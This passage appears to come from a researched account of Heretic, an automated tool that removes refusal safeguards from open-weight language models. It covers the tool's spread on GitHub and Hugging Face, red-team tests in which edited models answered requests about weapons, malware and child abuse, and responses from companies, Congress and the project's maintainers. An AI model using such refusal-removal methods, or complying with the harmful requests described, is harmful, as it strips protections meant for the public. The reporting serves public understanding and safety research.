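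Compliance rates can hide this failure because the judge read each model's reasoning as well as its answer. The most compliant model in the comparison, made with a different tool, gave no final answer to 80 requests, but the judge recorded only 41 refusals. At least 39 of the replies it counted as compliant therefore had no final answer.

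## Spread on Hugging Face, outside attention and the change of maintainer

People made and published Heretic models despite doubts about quality. From April 2026, a security company, journalists and members of the US Congress also took notice of abliterated models, and the coverage usually named Heretic.

### What the star, model and download counts measure

Heretic had 958 GitHub stars on the evening of its debut in the rankings. It had 9,476 on 24 February 2026, according to a list of AI projects preserved by Ecosyste.ms, and 18,072 on 2 April, according to a copy of Heretic on the code site Morph. The total reached about 21,700 in late May and about 44,000 by the end of November.

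| Date | Stars | Average gain per day since the previous date |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16 November 2025 | 958 | – |
| 24 February 2026 | 9,476 | 85 |
| 2 April 2026 | 18,072 | 232 |
| Late May 2026 | 21,700 | about 65 |
| End of November 2026 | 44,000 | about 120 |

The fastest growth in the table came in late February and March, before the national press had written about Heretic, so the press can't have caused it. A new version may have helped, since it let more people use the program, and on more models. Weidmann, who posts on Reddit as -p-e-w-, announced it on r/LocalLLaMA in mid-February in *Heretic 1.2 released*. He said that the program now needed up to 70% less graphics memory and could edit many models that handle images as well as text.

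GitHub stars are a poor measure of how many people use Heretic. People can star the repository without running the program, and those who download from Hugging Face a model already modified with Heretic have no reason to visit GitHub.

Counts of models come closer to measuring activity, but they count published files. In the February post Weidmann put the number of published Heretic models at more than 1,300, "including quants". Quants are compressed copies, and publishers often offer several sizes of the same model, so one edit can be counted many times. Heretic's project description gave the number as "well over 1,000" in March and "well over 3000" by June, with a link to every model on Hugging Face tagged "heretic". Uploaders choose their own tags, so the search misses Heretic models without the tag and includes any other model whose uploader added it.

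Two counts cover more than Heretic. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 report by the American radio network NPR, Hugging Face had over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The report drew on research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the Department of Homeland Security supports. The centre also found that abliterated models outnumbered those whose safeguards people had removed in other ways. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, reported that in July more than 6,500 models were tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". The two counts cover different categories, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth from May to July.

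Weidmann claimed a larger share for Heretic. In February he said that its 1,300 models made up over a third of all abliterated models ever released, and the great majority of those released since Heretic came out. He said separately that Heretic had produced two thirds of the uncensored models on Hugging Face.

The other figures give these claims some support. If 1,300 was more than a third, there were fewer than 3,900 abliterated models in February. NCITE's figure three months later was 6,000, an increase of at least 2,100. Weidmann's count of Heretic models rose by about 2,200 over the same period, to 3,500, so Heretic could account for nearly all of the increase. But 3,500 out of 6,000 is 58%, which is less than two thirds, and the share would be lower still if the total included models uncensored by retraining. The two counts may also treat compressed copies differently. Heretic was probably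 the leading abliteration tool by the middle of 2026, though its exact share is uncertain.

The most widely repeated number, 13 million downloads, also comes from Weidmann. It appeared on 25 May in a Financial Times investigation, which The Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The article and an alert to companies from the law firm Akerman both attributed this number and the figure of 3,500 models to him. PulseAugur's automated news summary, *Heretic tool removes Llama 3.3 guardrails, sees 13M downloads*, gave both numbers without attribution.

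Even if the figure is right, it measures downloads, not people. It averages about 3,700 downloads per model, and one enthusiast may download a dozen models, try several sizes of each and download them again on another machine. Automated systems download models too, and the total excludes people who get a copy from a friend. An April headline, "Millions Download Dangerous LLMs", treated the number of downloads of altered models as a number of people.

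### Warnings from outside the community

*Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes a test by Alice, a company that sells AI safety services. Alice used Heretic on six models and then sent them 110 requests about weapons, malware, phishing, violent extremism and child exploitation. The edited models complied with 96% to 100% of the harmful requests. One of them, from Nvidia's Nemotron family, went from refusing everything to refusing nothing. Orr, Alice's chief technology officer, inferred that the strength of a model's original safety training does not affect its resistance to abliteration.

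Six models are too few to support that. Other testers had found Heretic models that still refused a quarter or more of requests, and Weidmann had found some model families much harder to edit than others. Several of Alice's sample requests also included an explicit criminal purpose. Such requests are a good test of whether a model will refuse an obvious case, but a model that complies may still give a wrong or useless answer.

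Orr also wrote that Heretic had reached first place on GitHub's trending list. That would settle a point left open at its release, but Orr may have relied on the project's badge, which comes from an independent site. The post's star count of 17,800 on 17 April was out of date, since Heretic had more stars two weeks earlier.

The Financial Times worked with Alice on its tests and reported that its own staff had used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The edited model answered questions about poisons that the original refused. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the paper that removing safeguards used to take a more informed and persistent person and was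 now "much easier for the average person".

Ten minutes is faster than the roughly 45 minutes given in Heretic's project description for a Llama model with eight billion parameters on a powerful home graphics card, though the time depends on the machine and the length of the search. Akerman went further than the newspaper, telling companies in the alert that Heretic could strip all protections from models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and others in under ten minutes on "a standard laptop". The newspaper had timed one Llama model and had not mentioned a laptop.

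Still, removing refusals, which Labonne's readers had to do step by step in 2024, now took very little skill. Heretic's supporters and critics agreed on this, though it made the supporters proud and the critics anxious. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

There was much less evidence of actual harm. People run these models privately, so neither developers nor researchers can see what they ask, and the NPR report had to rely on anecdotes. Several X users said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. Someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building, according to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit group. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Only this last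 example, which Alice supplied, names Heretic, and it doesn't show that a crime took place.

Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worried less about the information abliterated models provide than about the encouragement they give. He described models with a "bubbly persona" that greeted a plan to build a bomb as a great idea, and asked how this might affect someone with no other social connection. The usual reply that the information is already online doesn't address this worry, because people don't get that encouragement from reading a web page. In November, a critic on Hacker News had raised a similar objection about people in crisis. It would take a separate study to find out how often edited models behave this way and whether their enthusiasm changes what people do.

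NCITE had taken its concerns to Congress in late April, when it demonstrated abliterated models to members of the House. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available such software was "on kind of the black market". The models were in fact free to download from Hugging Face, and no law or rule clearly barred most of them.

### How the companies responded

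Alice hadn't told Meta, Google or GitHub about its findings before it gave them to the Financial Times. Google replied that abliteration was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluated its own models rigorously before release. GitHub said it banned content directly supporting unlawful attacks but allowed source code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code had educational value and helped security researchers. Heretic could stay by that standard, since it contains no malware and only edits models.

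Meta would not comment on the findings. According to someone close to it, the company checks how dangerous its open models are before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce the danger sufficiently. Such an assessment is useful against abliteration only if testers judge the model by what it could do with its refusals removed.

Another defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model with no refusals has less to reveal. OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss, and the NPR report cited early research in which filtering out material on biological weapons reduced harmful answers. Ethayarajh doubted that filtering was enough, because a model trained without dangerous material might be "naive" and fail to detect malicious use. This is a real drawback while the safeguards are in place, but detecting misuse matters much less once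 someone has removed them.

Meta also sent the project a legal notice through a firm representing it, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a machine-written summary of an r/LocalLLaMA post from May. The project then removed all models derived from Llama from the repositories it controlled. In its announcement, which styled p-e-w "Chief Heretic", the project said it was "recanting" the models and criticised the circumstances in which Meta had created Llama. It closed by wishing for AI "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity". The summary presents this as a sincere commitment, but it was almost certainly sarcasm, since the announcement was full of jokes about heresy.

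The removal had a limited effect, because the project could take down only its own uploads. Heretic itself stayed on GitHub. The project responded to the notice by trying to depend less on American companies, and set up an official copy of the code on Codeberg, a hosting service in Germany. The project description linked to the copy by June. Weidmann told NPR that he was also working to keep his tool available if platforms such as Hugging Face took down abliterated models.

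### Weidmann's replies and users' reactions

Weidmann didn't deny that criminals might use Heretic. He told NPR that AI is a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminal use follows from models being "tools". He told Transformer that Heretic only "turns a model into an answering machine".

This is a fair description of the edit, since removing refusals doesn't give a model new knowledge or a criminal purpose. The comparison with a search engine works less well for models that can write software. Stokel-Walker cites tests that Anthropic published in September, in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. After the researchers removed its safety restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. A model that can carry out a task as well as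 explain it is more dangerous than a search engine, and the danger will grow as open models improve.

Weidmann's other argument was about power. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decided what was acceptable, which created a stifling intellectual climate, and that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, the existing power structure would be locked in forever. This goes further than the Hacker News complaint about developers' values, because it would apply even if every refusal were sensible. The argument is serious, and Alice and NCITE didn't address it in their warnings. But it depends on wide access helping ordinary people more than it helps those who would harm them, which is disputed, at least in cybersecurity. Researchers told NPR that defenders with the best closed models might still be ahead of attackers with open ones. If so, the attackers' access does less damage,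 but the defenders' advantage depends on the inequality that Weidmann objected to.

Weidmann seems to have welcomed the publicity. In the post that PulseAugur summarized, he shared the Financial Times article on r/LocalLLaMA, beginning with the newspaper's account of how it had used Heretic on Llama. The newspaper had printed that passage as a warning, but it was also a recommendation to people who wanted such a tool.

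Users of a general technology forum on Lemmy, a network of sites similar to Reddit, were dismissive for a different reason. A link that beep posted there to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* finished with a score of minus 19. In the most popular comment, Yliaster called the headline clickbait because the article didn't name any free, private models. Yliaster described the rest as "waffling about security concerns nobody cares about", or at least nobody who had clicked on such a title. Another user posted a link to a search for uncensored models.

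Irdial took the risks more seriously, but pointed out that the training data behind illicit answers was already openly available. Irdial was more worried about models flooding the web with misinformation and propaganda. The thread shows that the same article could alarm a legislator and disappoint a reader who had hoped for a shopping list, but it had only seven comments and came from a general forum, so it can't represent the local LLM community.

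Yliaster also complained that Hugging Face wasn't very friendly to people without technical knowledge, and someone replied that they could be chatting within ten minutes using a desktop program. The exchange is relevant to Orr's warning that "any teenager" could download an abliterated model, because it shows that some people who wanted one still found the process confusing but could easily get help.

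### Hugging Face's content policy

By November attention had shifted from Heretic to Hugging Face, which hosted the models made with it. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker argued that it is unclear whether this covers abliterated models, because removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean designing it for an attack. On this reading, the policy doesn't cover Weidmann's "answering machine", because a model that answers everything isn't designed for any particular purpose.

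In early October Hugging Face did remove one model, a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as abliterated for offensive cyber work. Its creator kept another abliterated version on the site, under a plainer name and with conditions that users had to accept before downloading it. The name alone doesn't seem to explain the removal, because Stokel-Walker found other models still advertised for offensive security, including one whose makers said it had produced ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer when asked why it had removed one and left the others. This suggests that it was enforcing its policy case by case, perhaps only after complaints.

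Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called the site "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but saw that as different from giving everyone finished models. This is a better argument against hosting the models than against Heretic, although Heretic has reduced the difference by making safeguards so easy to remove. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic". Like Alice, CrowdStrike sells protection against the threats it describes, which is a reason to be cautious about its claims, but not to dismiss them.

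Andrew Arditi, whose team did the research that abliteration is based on, did not take a side, telling Transformer, "I honestly feel a bit torn." His team's reassuring assessment of the risk in 2024 had concerned weaker models and came before anyone had automated the search for a good edit.

### The successor project

By then other people were also working on Heretic, and Weidmann had credited them with the main features of the February release. People who had contributed code could join the project's official Hugging Face organisation, also called Heretic, which was set up to publish and curate good abliterated models. The program's licence let anyone copy, change and republish it on the same terms, so others could continue the project without its founder and without asking permission.

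Weidmann died in November 2026. The original repository, where he had posted a notice in July, closed with a farewell on 28 November and became a read-only archive. People can still copy its code but can't submit changes or report bugs there.

Vinay Umrethe now runs a successor, also called Heretic, which was on GitHub by 2 December. According to the Japanese news site GIGAZINE, Umrethe also took over administering the Hugging Face organisation. The 44,000 stars stayed with the archived repository, so a low star count for the new one would not mean people had lost interest.

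Weidmann described the original as "fully automatic censorship removal", while Umrethe's successor is described more broadly as "training-free language model modification". Its listed uses include removing censorship, suppressing "slop" (the stock phrasing typical of AI writing) and reducing sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user). The work on slop began under Weidmann, since the April copy of the project already included a configuration for it. Reducing sycophancy might also help with the drop in TruthfulQA scores, if abliteration does make models more agreeable.
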